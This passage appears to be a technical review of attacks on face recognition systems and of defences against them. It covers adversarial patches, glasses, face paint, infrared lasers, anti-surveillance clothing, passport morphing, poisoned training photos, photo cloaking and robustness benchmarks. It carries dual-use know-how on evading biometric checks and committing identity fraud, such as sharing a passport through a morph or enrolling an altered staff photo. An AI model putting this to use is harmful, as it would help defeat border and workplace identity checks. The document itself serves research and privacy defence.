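On a 10 × 10 grid with black as 0 and white as 1, a checkerboard has a total variation of about 133, while a patch split into one black half and one white half has a total variation of 10. From a distance, the checkerboard would blur into grey, but the two halves would stay distinct.

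The third term is the non-printability score. If $C$ is the set of colours the printer can reproduce, the score is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p) = \sum_{i,j}\ \prod_{c\in C} |p_{i,j}-c|$$

A pixel with a printable colour adds nothing, because one factor in its product is zero. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.5 would add 0 and a white pixel, at 1, would add 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

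The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance these terms against the attack. If the weights are too large, the patch is smooth and printable but barely affects the similarity score.

### Eyeglass frames, hats and printed masks

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed colourful adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames, which they used for dodging and impersonation. Frames cover part of the face near the eyes, and wearing them is not suspicious in itself. They also introduced the non-printability score in this work. In 2019 Komkov and Petiushko moved the pattern to a paper sticker on a hat. Their attack, AdvHat, targeted ArcFace. It simulated how the sticker bends around the wearer's head and included a total variation term in its objective.

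Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, classify both the frames and the hat sticker as conspicuous and easily disrupted by changes in the surroundings. They also point out that the size of a pattern strongly affects how well it works. AdvHat worked better when the sticker covered 10% of the image than when it covered 6%. In another sticker attack, increasing the coverage from 0.5% to 2.5% raised the success rate from 10% to about 90%. Comparing the success rates of two wearable attacks therefore means little unless the patterns cover similar areas.

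A flat sticker also fits poorly on a curved, moving face. AT3D, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe, instead produces a patterned three-dimensional surface that the attacker prints and wears over part of the face. It uses a 3D morphable model, which represents a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of common variations in shape and colouring:

$$S = \bar{S} + \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad T = \bar{T} + \sum_i b_i t_i$$

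$S$ is the shape and $T$ is the surface colouring. The attacker adjusts the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ instead of moving each point of the surface. Small changes to the weights still produce a smooth, face-like surface, so the search avoids much of the fine noise that a printer would lose and that might affect only the surrogate network. AT3D transfers better to hidden models than flat perturbations do, and it can fool both the matcher and some checks for fake faces. It requires specialised 3D printing and a close fit to the wearer's face.

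Most tests of physical attacks take place in laboratories. Researchers photograph people wearing the printed object, then give the pictures to an open-source model or a commercial service. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. It cites 26 of them for tests of this kind and only four for tests on complete systems in uncontrolled conditions, such as unlocking a phone.

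### Infrared laser glasses

Some attacks use light instead of a printed pattern. ProjAttacker, another method that Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe, projects an adversarial mask onto the face, which requires a projector and controlled lighting. An earlier attack, Invisible Mask, used three infrared lamps on a cap. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* reports that Invisible Mask was physically tested with one attacker and succeeded against four targets.

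The same paper introduces Agile, a pair of glasses with a small laser that points into the camera instead of at the wearer's face. Camera sensors typically respond to wavelengths of 400 to 1,000 nanometres, while people see only up to about 700. As the beam passes through the camera's lenses, it interferes with itself and produces rings around a bright spot. The rings add red to parts of the image and blur the face. One of the two lasers tested has a wavelength of 685 nanometres, just inside the visible range, so its beam may be slightly visible.

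The effect depends on the laser's power. A weak beam can shift the face's embedding enough to match a stranger's, a stronger one can hide the features that identify the wearer, and the strongest can prevent the system from detecting a face. If a gate opens only after it detects a face that is not on a block list, the attacker must avoid recognition without preventing detection.

Power settings chosen by trial and error mostly failed. Five attackers each tried 190 settings against FaceNet, and on average 18 settings (9.4%) hid the wearer's identity. Impersonating a chosen person was far harder. Fifteen attackers tried all 190 settings against each of five randomly selected targets, for 2,850 attempts per target. They succeeded 22, 17 and 6 times against three of the targets and never against the other two. When any match counted, all 15 attackers could match at least one of 1,000 people in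 a database.

Agile first simulates the laser on photographs, then selects promising power settings and, for impersonation, pairs of attackers and targets whose faces are already suitable. The paper gives an example of an 80% success rate within about eight seconds, compared with an average of 283.5 seconds for trying every setting. This planning requires knowledge of the network, the camera and the faces in the database. Because the pairs are selected, the success rate for impersonation doesn't measure the risk to a randomly chosen victim.

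### A forehead patch built from similarity scores

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a patch without using gradients. Their method, GaP, treats ArcFace as a surrogate that returns only similarity scores. It starts with a blank rectangle on the forehead and repeats three steps:

1. Generate a batch of random, soft-edged ellipses.
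2. Add each one separately to the current patch and measure how similar the altered face is to two photographs of the same person.
3. Keep the ellipse that lowers the total similarity most.

The search restarts from a blank patch at regular intervals and keeps the best patch found so far. Each round uses about 32 queries. The paper gives the total as about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another, which would be roughly 310 or 625 rounds. Because the finished patch is meant to work on any face and transfer to other networks, the attacker does not need to query the target system.

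GaP has no separate terms for smoothness or printability. The soft ellipses make the patch fairly smooth, and it is always greyscale and symmetrical. The limits on colour and symmetry also helped the attack. Success against ArcFace on LFW was 80.7% with both limits, 70.1% when the patch could have colours and 65.4% when it didn't have to be symmetrical. Removing either limit cannot make the best possible patch worse, so the limits must have made a good patch easier to find.

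The table gives dodging success rates on LFW photographs with a digitally added patch. The second row uses a piece of another person's forehead.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle without an optimised pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, nearly all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. On FaceNet, an unoptimised patch showing another person's forehead succeeds in more than two-thirds of cases, so the 86.4% success rate is weaker evidence that the pattern itself transfers. The strip just above the eyebrows matters most, since removing the patch's lower edge almost eliminated the effect, while trimming the top made little difference.

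For the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. Kaznacheev and colleagues recorded 60-second videos indoors and in daylight outdoors. They compared the face in each frame with a gallery of LFW or CelebA photographs, plus ten reference pictures of each participant. ArcFace misidentified 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet misidentified 92% to 99%. Error rates were higher with CelebA, perhaps because it contains more people who might resemble the altered face.

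The physical results include no figures for the same people wearing no patch or a plain one, so they don't show how many of the errors the pattern caused. Frames from the same walk are also not separate encounters, so if ArcFace picks the right person in about a third of them, a system that combines its results over the whole walk might still identify the wearer.

### Painted stripes and chevrons

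*Adversarial Camouflage* uses face paint instead of the printed patch. Borsukiewicz and colleagues limit the design to stripes or chevrons, which a person can copy by hand, and optimise only their width, angle and colours. Each stripe must be at least one-sixteenth of the image's width. In the constrained version, the colours must also stay close to a chosen palette.

At each step, their program overlays the same pattern on every face at 40% opacity, computes the photographs' average similarity to unpainted pictures, and uses the gradient to update the pattern's width, angle and colours. They also tested ten slightly different versions of each optimised pattern to allow for imprecise painting. Recognition accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but it changed by 4.3 points on one network.

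They first used GPT-5.2 to add the patterns realistically to photographs of 32 people. They then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. Painting took five to ten minutes per pattern. The table shows recognition accuracy for selected networks and the average for all ten. The last two columns show results for the most effective pattern, a chevron with unconstrained colours.

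| Network | No paint | Random pattern, painted | Chevron, painted | Chevron, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| Average of ten networks | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

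The best constrained pattern, a set of stripes, lowered average accuracy to 82.8%. Both patterns clearly reduced accuracy more than random paint did, but most of the drop came from a few weaker networks. The simulation greatly overestimated the effect and was wrong about which networks were vulnerable. IResNet18 looked far weaker than TransFace in the simulation but was more accurate on painted volunteers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation generally ranks patterns and networks correctly, but it ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

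The test conditions favoured recognition. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed each volunteer on one day under steady lighting, and they set the match thresholds using photographs from that session. The paint lowered similarity scores on every network, but often not enough to push them below the threshold. With a stricter threshold, which a search of millions of people would need, the same reductions might cause more missed matches.

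Several volunteers also reported being unable to unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Apple's threshold is strict, but don't report how many people tried. Face ID also maps the face with infrared light, which may reflect from paint differently than visible light does, so the reports are weak evidence that the visible design works.

Simple disguises are a useful comparison because they need no calculation. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested 50 of 120 ideas from designers in a laboratory, where 19 defeated recognition. They turned these into seven disguises. Fourteen people wore them past cameras in a corridor, a hall and at a control gate, and a larger trial at the gate involved 39 people of different ethnicities.

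Recognition was already poor in the corridor and hall, so a missed match there is weak evidence that a disguise worked. The larger trial therefore concentrated on the gate. Some results contradicted earlier papers on similar objects, and Petrelli and colleagues infer that the success of adversarial glasses and masks depends more on the calculated pattern than on the object itself. The failure of GaP's plain rectangle against ArcFace supports this view.

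### Clothing that hides a body

Many products sold in 2026 put an adversarial pattern on a shirt or sweater. Their makers often describe them as protection against face recognition, but most tests have used person detectors such as YOLO, which draw boxes around people and other objects in a scene. A face matcher receives only the cropped face, with little or no clothing in it, so a shirt has almost no direct effect on the embedding.

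Clothing could still prevent a match indirectly if a system detects bodies first and searches for faces only inside the boxes drawn around them. Cap_able, an Italian maker of patterned knitwear, similarly argues that face analysis often doesn't start if the software labels the wearer as an animal, according to Business Insider. But a system that looks for faces directly skips body detection. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that Cap_able's garments protect a wearer whose whole body is in the picture, but that a face on its own can still be recognised.

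Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection. Bill Swearingen, a US security specialist, raised more than 92,000 Swiss francs for a clothing project called noRecognition. According to ICTjournal's *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), he says he ran 31.7 million tests to find patterns that confuse various algorithms. He keeps the most effective patterns offline so that camera makers cannot prepare countermeasures, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check. The clothing doesn't stop a camera from recording, so someone could search the footage later with different software.

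The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* independently tested several products. A reporter walked past an Imou security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. All four products from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing avoided the alert. The garments failed against a second program, which detected body poses through a webcam.

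This is good evidence that some garments can defeat one person detector, but the test involved one tester and one camera model and did not measure whether a face matcher could identify the wearer. The published tests of Simon Weckert's camouflage shirt have the same limitation. Koebler (2026) watched the shirt in use for *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, and Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* reports that Weckert tested it on YOLO. The shirt is an art project and is not sold in shops, according to Yanko Design's *AI Surveillance Cameras Can’t See Through This Jacket*.

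Face recognition companies also have an interest in whether such clothing works. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that when Cap_able's clothing attracted attention in 2023, the Russian firm NtechLab said its technology still worked. A fair test would have the same people walk past the same cameras in patterned and plain clothes, then count how often the system failed to detect a person and how often it failed to match a face.

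Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that adversarial clothing is mostly security theatre, and adds that even a tested pattern could stop working after a software update. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, considers the clothing more useful as a statement about privacy than as reliable protection.

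### Glasses that block infrared light

Anti-recognition glasses on sale usually have lenses that block or reflect the infrared light some systems use to map a face, whereas the printed frames of 2016 used a pattern to mislead a network. Face ID, for example, measures the shape of a face by projecting more than 30,000 infrared dots onto it. Ordinary cameras use visible light, which passes through clear lenses.

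Reflectacles, whose Ghost model costs $208, sells its products as "anti facial recognition glasses". Zenni Optical claims more narrowly that its ID Guard coating helps disrupt unwanted tracking by reflecting near-infrared light. 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that the coating blocked infrared light and made it impossible to unlock an iPhone with Face ID. In a Mozilla Foundation test, Reflectacles glasses also prevented face unlock on an iPhone, and a colleague of the tester had the same result with face login on a Windows computer, but the glasses did not stop an Imou camera from detecting a person.

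Visible-light matching is the more relevant test for surveillance. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) reports that the security research firm IPVM tested infrared-blocking glasses against five major video recognition systems, and all five correctly identified the wearer. The glasses did no better than ordinary sunglasses. CaraComp sells face recognition software, and its article contradicts itself about whether the glasses defeated Face ID, but the video result is what one would expect from lenses that block only infrared light.

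Glasses that emit infrared light can affect ordinary cameras, but they may not protect the wearer from newer face detectors. Privacy Visor, an older research design, used infrared lamps to stop face detectors from finding the wearer. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* tested two newer detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on the design's published pictures, and both found the faces.

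## Altering the photographs a face recognition system stores

An attacker can alter a photograph that a face recognition system has stored instead of the one its camera takes. The effect depends on how the system uses the stored photograph. Altering a gallery photograph, which the system compares with new faces, changes only those comparisons. Altering a training photograph can change the score between two photographs the attacker has never touched, because the training set helps determine the network's parameters.

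Many systems keep the gallery separate from the training set. A developer trains a network on a large collection of faces, and customers then enrol people by adding photographs to a gallery, without further training. According to *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021), Amazon's service seems to work this way, while Microsoft's also updates its model on the photographs that customers upload.

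### One passport for two people

The best-known attack on stored photographs is face morphing, which blends two or more faces into a single picture. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced it to the academic literature with the example of a man wanted by the police who wants to fly abroad and asks a friend for help. The friend can apply for a passport with a morph of both their faces. If the morph resembles each of them closely enough, they can share the passport (Ferrara and Franco, 2022). The passport is genuine, so it passes checks for forgery.

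Making a morph takes little skill. Some programs line up the eyes, nose and mouth in the two photographs and average the images, while others use generative AI. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that retouching, or printing and scanning, can remove visible flaws. A morph works best when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race, because a border guard also has to accept it.

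A simplified calculation shows why one picture can match two people. Suppose the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles and the morph's embedding lies halfway between them. Its cosine similarity to each is cos 45°, or about 0.71. The camera at the border takes a new picture of one of them. If two ordinary photographs of the same person score 0.62, the new picture would score about 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.44 against the morph, which is above a match threshold of 0.40. With a morph of three people, the score would be about 0.36, which is below the threshold.

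Raising the threshold to 0.50 would stop the two-person morph but also reject some honest travellers with old or poor passport photographs. A more accurate network doesn't necessarily help, because if it raises the score between two genuine photographs to 0.80, the morph's score rises to 0.57.

NIST's results fit this pattern. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises figures for five leading developers that NIST's Mei Ngan presented in May 2026. The developers' algorithms missed far fewer ordinary matches than they had seven years earlier, but were little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes that the morphing problem will disappear if developers build algorithms that can tell twins apart, since these would have to reject even a very close resemblance.

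### Detecting morphs

Since recognition networks accept morphs, passport offices and border agencies need separate software to find them. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the suspicious photograph alone. A differential detector also uses a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate.

Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that, in July 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The University of Bologna's detector missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques, but it missed more after the morphs were printed and scanned, a routine step in countries that accept passport applications by post.

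According to NIST, by August 2025 the best single-image detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent and caught 72% to 90%. In the May 2026 presentation, Ngan's example of a leading differential detector caught about 72% with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs. The German security company secunet says its own detector caught 82% of high-quality, manually made morphs in NIST's test at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%.

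Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work if morphs are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, but suppose one traveller in 10,000 uses one. Among a million travellers, a detector that catches 72% of morphs at that false alarm rate would find 72 of the 100 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest people, so about one alarm in 140 would be correct. NIST's *FATE MORPH* ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still produce about 3,000 false alarms. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

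Morphing software is also improving. *DCMorph* (2026) uses diffusion models to make morphs that fooled four recognition systems more often than those from existing methods did, and that were hard for current detectors to catch. In *Arc2Morph* (2026), Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues generate morphs from face embeddings instead of blending pixels. They trace the problem to passport offices that accept photographs taken without supervision. If the office takes the photograph itself, an attacker cannot submit a morph this way, whatever software they have. Ngan considers the most effective defence to be keeping manipulated photographs out of applications.

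### A staff photograph with two identities

Many workplaces also let people submit their own photographs. Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, consider an attendance system whose administrator asks employees to send in pictures. A dishonest employee wants an outsider to pass as them while still being able to use the system. The employee therefore submits an image $x'$ that must satisfy two conditions:

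$$\cos\big(f(x'), f(s)\big) \ge \tau_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(f(x'), f(t)\big) \ge \tau_2$$

Here $s$ is a photograph of the outsider and $t$ is one of the employee. The threshold $\tau_1$ is for recognising a face at the door, and $\tau_2$ is for adding a picture to the employee's record.

AdvFaceGAN adds a faint perturbation to the outsider's photograph instead of visibly blending the two faces. A generator network produces the perturbation from both photographs. During training, a second network penalises images that look unnatural, a loss term keeps the image's structure close to the original, and several face recognition models measure the altered photograph's similarity to both people. Earlier impersonation attacks aimed only for similarity to the target. Huang et al. found that accepting slightly less similarity to the target greatly increased similarity to the original person.

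In their example, which uses the Chinese cloud service Aliyun, the outsider's ordinary photograph scored below 15% against each of the employee's three stored pictures. The altered image scored 72%, 73% and 69%, which met Aliyun's recommended threshold of 69% for adding a picture to a person's record. A different photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the altered image, just above the search threshold of 67.87%. A slightly stricter setting would have stopped this particular altered image.

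The outsider shows the camera at the door a real, unaltered face, so a check for masks or printed photographs finds nothing suspicious. The attack is weakest when the administrator reviews the image. Unlike a morph, which resembles both people, the image looks like the outsider, so an administrator who knows the employee could notice that it shows someone else. The attack is more plausible in a large organisation or when nobody compares the new picture with the old ones. Huang et al. add that a corrupt administrator could enrol such images for any employee, including the chief executive.

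### Backdoors in the training set

An attacker who can reach the training data can make the network itself respond to a chosen object. Xinyun Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a backdoor, a hidden rule that a network learns from poisoned training examples. *FoggySight* (2020) describes the attack as altering a small number of training photographs so that the network associates a pattern, such as a particular pair of glasses, with one person's identity. Anyone who later wears the glasses can pass as that person. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a success rate above 90%.

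The printed glasses of 2016 carried a pattern calculated to fool an existing network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the glasses first and the network then learns to respond to them. The developer may not notice, because the network still recognises people normally when they are not wearing the glasses. Most poisoning attacks on regression models instead try to make predictions worse in general.

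Wenger and colleagues tested physical backdoors more thoroughly in 2020, using seven everyday objects and 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. The attacks could be highly successful, but the object's position mattered, because the networks relied mostly on features near the centre of the face. Four defences designed for digitally added patterns failed against real objects.

These experiments used classifiers that identified people from a fixed list. A system that compares embeddings is harder to attack this way, because the backdoor would have to move the embedding of anyone wearing the glasses close to the target's. An attacker who can only add photographs to the gallery cannot plant a backdoor unless the system trains on its gallery.

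### Cloaking photographs before posting them

People who want to avoid recognition can alter stored photographs too. Companies such as Clearview AI have collected billions of pictures from the web to identify people without their consent. Someone who alters their photographs before posting them can mislead a system that later collects them, even if that person can't control the pictures a surveillance camera takes.

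Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call such a perturbation a cloak. For each photograph $x$, their program picks a photograph $x_T$ of someone whose embedding is very different and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x \oplus \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

where $\Phi$ is a surrogate network, $x \oplus \delta$ is the cloaked photograph and $\rho$ limits the visible change. Simply pushing the embedding as far as possible from the original could produce extreme values that a tracker would notice. Moving it towards another real face avoids this.

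A system that collects the cloaked photographs associates the user's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. An ordinary photograph of the user then falls outside that region and matches another person. Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users at least 95% of the time and succeeded in every test against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of a user's photographs were uncloaked, a second, decoy identity kept protection above 80%.

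Cherepanova and colleagues objected that Fawkes assumed a tracker would train a model on each user's photographs, whereas the best systems use a network trained in advance and add the photographs to a gallery. Their tool, LowKey, which is the dodging attack Croft and colleagues later tested, targets the gallery. It moves a photograph's embedding away from the original's in four surrogate networks at once, while a separate term limits visible changes to the picture. The calculation also includes face detection and alignment.

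They tested both tools on a data set of 530 celebrities, altering every gallery photograph of 100 of them. For Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows the share of new, unaltered photographs that each service identified correctly. "Top 50" means the right person appeared among the 50 closest gallery pictures, which matters because police may examine a list of suspects.

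| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its creators' tests. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that those tests used a gallery of only 50 images. The small gallery alone can't explain the difference, because adding people makes it harder for a system to find the right one.

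### The retraining objection

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that even LowKey offers false security because the user has to choose a perturbation before posting a photograph. Once a tracker has copied the photograph, the user can't change that copy, but the tracker can retrain or replace its network at any time. A person's face changes slowly, so a photograph from age 20 can still identify them at 30, and the perturbation would have to mislead every network the tracker might use in those years.

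Someone who wears camouflage in front of a camera, by contrast, has an advantage over the system's operator, because the operator has already chosen the network and the wearer can try a new design the next day.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on the same set of celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they altered all of one person's stored photographs and no one else's. With an older network called WebFace, the system misidentified 55% to 77% of that person's new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

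They then took the role of a tracker who knows about the tools. They ran the public versions of Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of other people, 265 in total, and retrained WebFace to give the original and altered pictures similar embeddings. They didn't need to know how the tools worked. After the retraining, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average person. The task is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations are already fixed and can't be adapted to the new network.

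A tracker could also do nothing and wait for a better network. The original Fawkes misled only WebFace, its own surrogate. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and misled several other networks, but it failed against MagFace and a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP retrained on faces. LowKey misled MagFace but largely failed against the retrained CLIP, whose error rate was 16% with LowKey's protection and about 8% without it.

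These results support the waiting strategy less firmly than the retraining strategy. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the failures show that the perturbations transferred poorly to different networks, not that they became less effective over time. Retraining CLIP on faces also removed most of its resistance to LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues restored that resistance by averaging the old and new parameters, but they appear to have chosen the proportions partly by how well the result resisted the attack, which a tracker who was only waiting could not do.

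A separate experiment with ordinary image classifiers gives better evidence about whether perturbations keep working on newer networks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues created perturbations using four networks available in 2015 and tested them on later ones. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly. The perturbations were much less effective against one from October 2020, which classified 57% of the altered images correctly and 83% of the unaltered ones.

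A tracker can use a more resistant network without making the system less accurate. Fawkes and LowKey tend to move a user's stored photographs away from all real faces, so a new picture of that user has no close match. The system can run its most accurate network first and use the resistant one only when the best match is weak. In the experiments, the best match was weak for fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures.

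Trackers can also look for the alterations. A detector trained on 25 people's photographs found 99.8% of both the strongest Fawkes alterations and LowKey's alterations in pictures of 20 other people, with very few false alarms. A tracker could use it to discard altered photographs and keep any unaltered ones. A single unaltered picture online greatly weakened the protection, and many people posted photographs long before these tools existed.

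The tools' developers could best respond by adding secret randomness for each user, so that a tracker couldn't learn from copies of the public program. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this but knew of no tool that did it, and a future network might resist such perturbations anyway. They conclude that protection has to come from legislation. Their tests used carefully prepared photographs and only one protected person at a time, which may have made the tracker's task easier, but neither condition affects the argument about who acts last.

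### Newer tools

*Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs against both face recognition and face-swapping software, which puts one person's face into another's picture or video. It first creates a version of the user's face with the same pose and style but a slightly different identity. The difference between the two faces' embeddings gives a direction that mainly affects identity, so the perturbation can target identity rather than pose or lighting. The perturbation covers only the face and changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels.

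On photographs of celebrities, Phantom kept the right person from being the top match in 95.0% of cases on average, and from appearing in the top five in 89.6%. It also prevented up to 98.2% of face swaps from matching the person. In the recognition tests, Kim and colleagues tested four networks (IRSE50, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace), each with perturbations built using the other three.

These results show good transfer to existing networks, but they don't address the retraining objection. None of the four networks had trained on Phantom's output, and a tracker with access to the program could generate as many examples as it needed. The test may also overstate transfer to unfamiliar systems, because Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that IRSE50 responds to perturbations much like MobileFace. Protection fell when the test counted the top five matches instead of only the top one, which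 suggests that a police list of 50 candidates would include more users.

Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, review 112 ways to hide identity in pictures. They define de-identification more strictly than Fawkes or LowKey do, requiring that neither software nor a human observer recognise the person. Replacing the face with a synthetic one can meet this standard and leaves much less for a retrained network to recover, but it also prevents friends from recognising the person, which defeats the purpose of many posted photographs. Some programs let a person with a secret key restore the original face.

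Wei and colleagues consider editing pictures after capture the most flexible approach, but also the most vulnerable to re-identification. Some newer designs build the protection into the camera, with lenses or sensors that suppress identifying details before a digital picture exists. Such a camera gives trackers no clear photograph to collect, but it protects only the people it films, and its owner has to choose to install it.

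## How well face recognition systems withstand attack

Developers can defend a face recognition system by training its network to resist perturbations, or by having the system clean each image before it computes an embedding. The system can also reject images that look altered. It can check for a mask or a printed photograph in front of the camera, and for false images that did not come from the camera.

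### Training, blurring and restoring

Adversarial training needs some adjustment for face recognition. A classifier has a fixed list of labels to protect, but a face network has to compare people who were not in its training data. The developer can instead penalise the network when a perturbation turns an embedding:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{rec}}(\theta, x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(1 - \cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x))\big)\Big]$$

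Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the ordinary recognition loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training on the penalty alone would favour a network that gives every face the same embedding, because no perturbation could then change the embedding's direction. A network trained with a large $\lambda$ may therefore be worse at telling people apart. Some attacks also remain effective after adversarial training, as Zhou and colleagues' transfer experiments showed.

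Blurring takes much less computation. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which cancels fine noise. Suppose the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, and a perturbation changes three neighbouring pixels by +8, −8 and +8 brightness levels. After blurring, the change to the middle pixel is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. But if the perturbation changes all three pixels by +8, the middle pixel still changes by 8. An attacker who expects blurring can include it in the gradient calculation and look for a smoother perturbation.

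Restoration uses a second neural network to estimate what the image looked like before the alteration. This can remove noise that simple averaging leaves behind. However, the restoration network is itself a regression model that outputs an image, like the colourisation and MRI networks that earlier attacks succeeded against, so an attacker can target it too.

### The IJCB 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that compared these defences on the same images. Entrants received photographs from CelebA and LFW, some clean and some altered by ten kinds of attack. The organisers then tested the entries on hidden photographs similar to those in visa applications, with 11,000 pairs showing the same person and 100,000 showing different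 people.

The hidden test used four attacks. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of FGSM. SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image so that the perturbation transfers better, and PI-FGSM adds its noise in patches. The other two attacks use no gradients. Grid occlusion draws black lines across the face, and the "most significant bit" attack changes the bits that contribute most to each pixel's value. Changing the top bit of an 8-bit pixel shifts its brightness by 128 levels, so the damage is easy to see.

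The organisers ranked recognition systems by a robustness score:

$$(1 - \text{EER}) \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

The score is (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR), where EER is the equal error rate under attack and ASR is the attack success rate. The winning system, from Team-Roma, had an EER of 25.93% and an ASR of 30.84%, so it scored 0.7407 × 0.6916, or 0.5123. A system that guessed by coin toss would score about 0.25. The score can hide important differences between systems. A system with an EER of 10% and an ASR of 40% scores 0.54, and so does one with an EER of 40% and an ASR of 10%, although the second would be useless for checking identity.

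The table shows the attack success rates for three entries. A fourth was nearly identical to the restoration entry.

| Test | FaceNet with blurring | IR-SE50 with restoration | Siamese network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid occlusion | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, most significant bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
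| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
| Equal error rate without an attack | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Overall robustness score | 0.5123 | 0.4239 | 0.2393 |

Blurring seems to have worked well against the SI-FGSM attack, but the changes to the most significant bits made 81.75% of genuine matches fail. Blurring spreads a large change to a pixel, or a black line, over the neighbouring pixels rather than removing it.

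Tremoço and colleagues credit the winner's success partly to blurring, but no entry used the same network, FaceNet, without blurring. FaceNet may simply be hard to fool with perturbations built on ArcFace, the surrogate in the challenge. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a plain transfer attack rarely fooled FaceNet but usually fooled IRSE50, the kind of network used in the restoration entry. The winner was also much more accurate on clean images.

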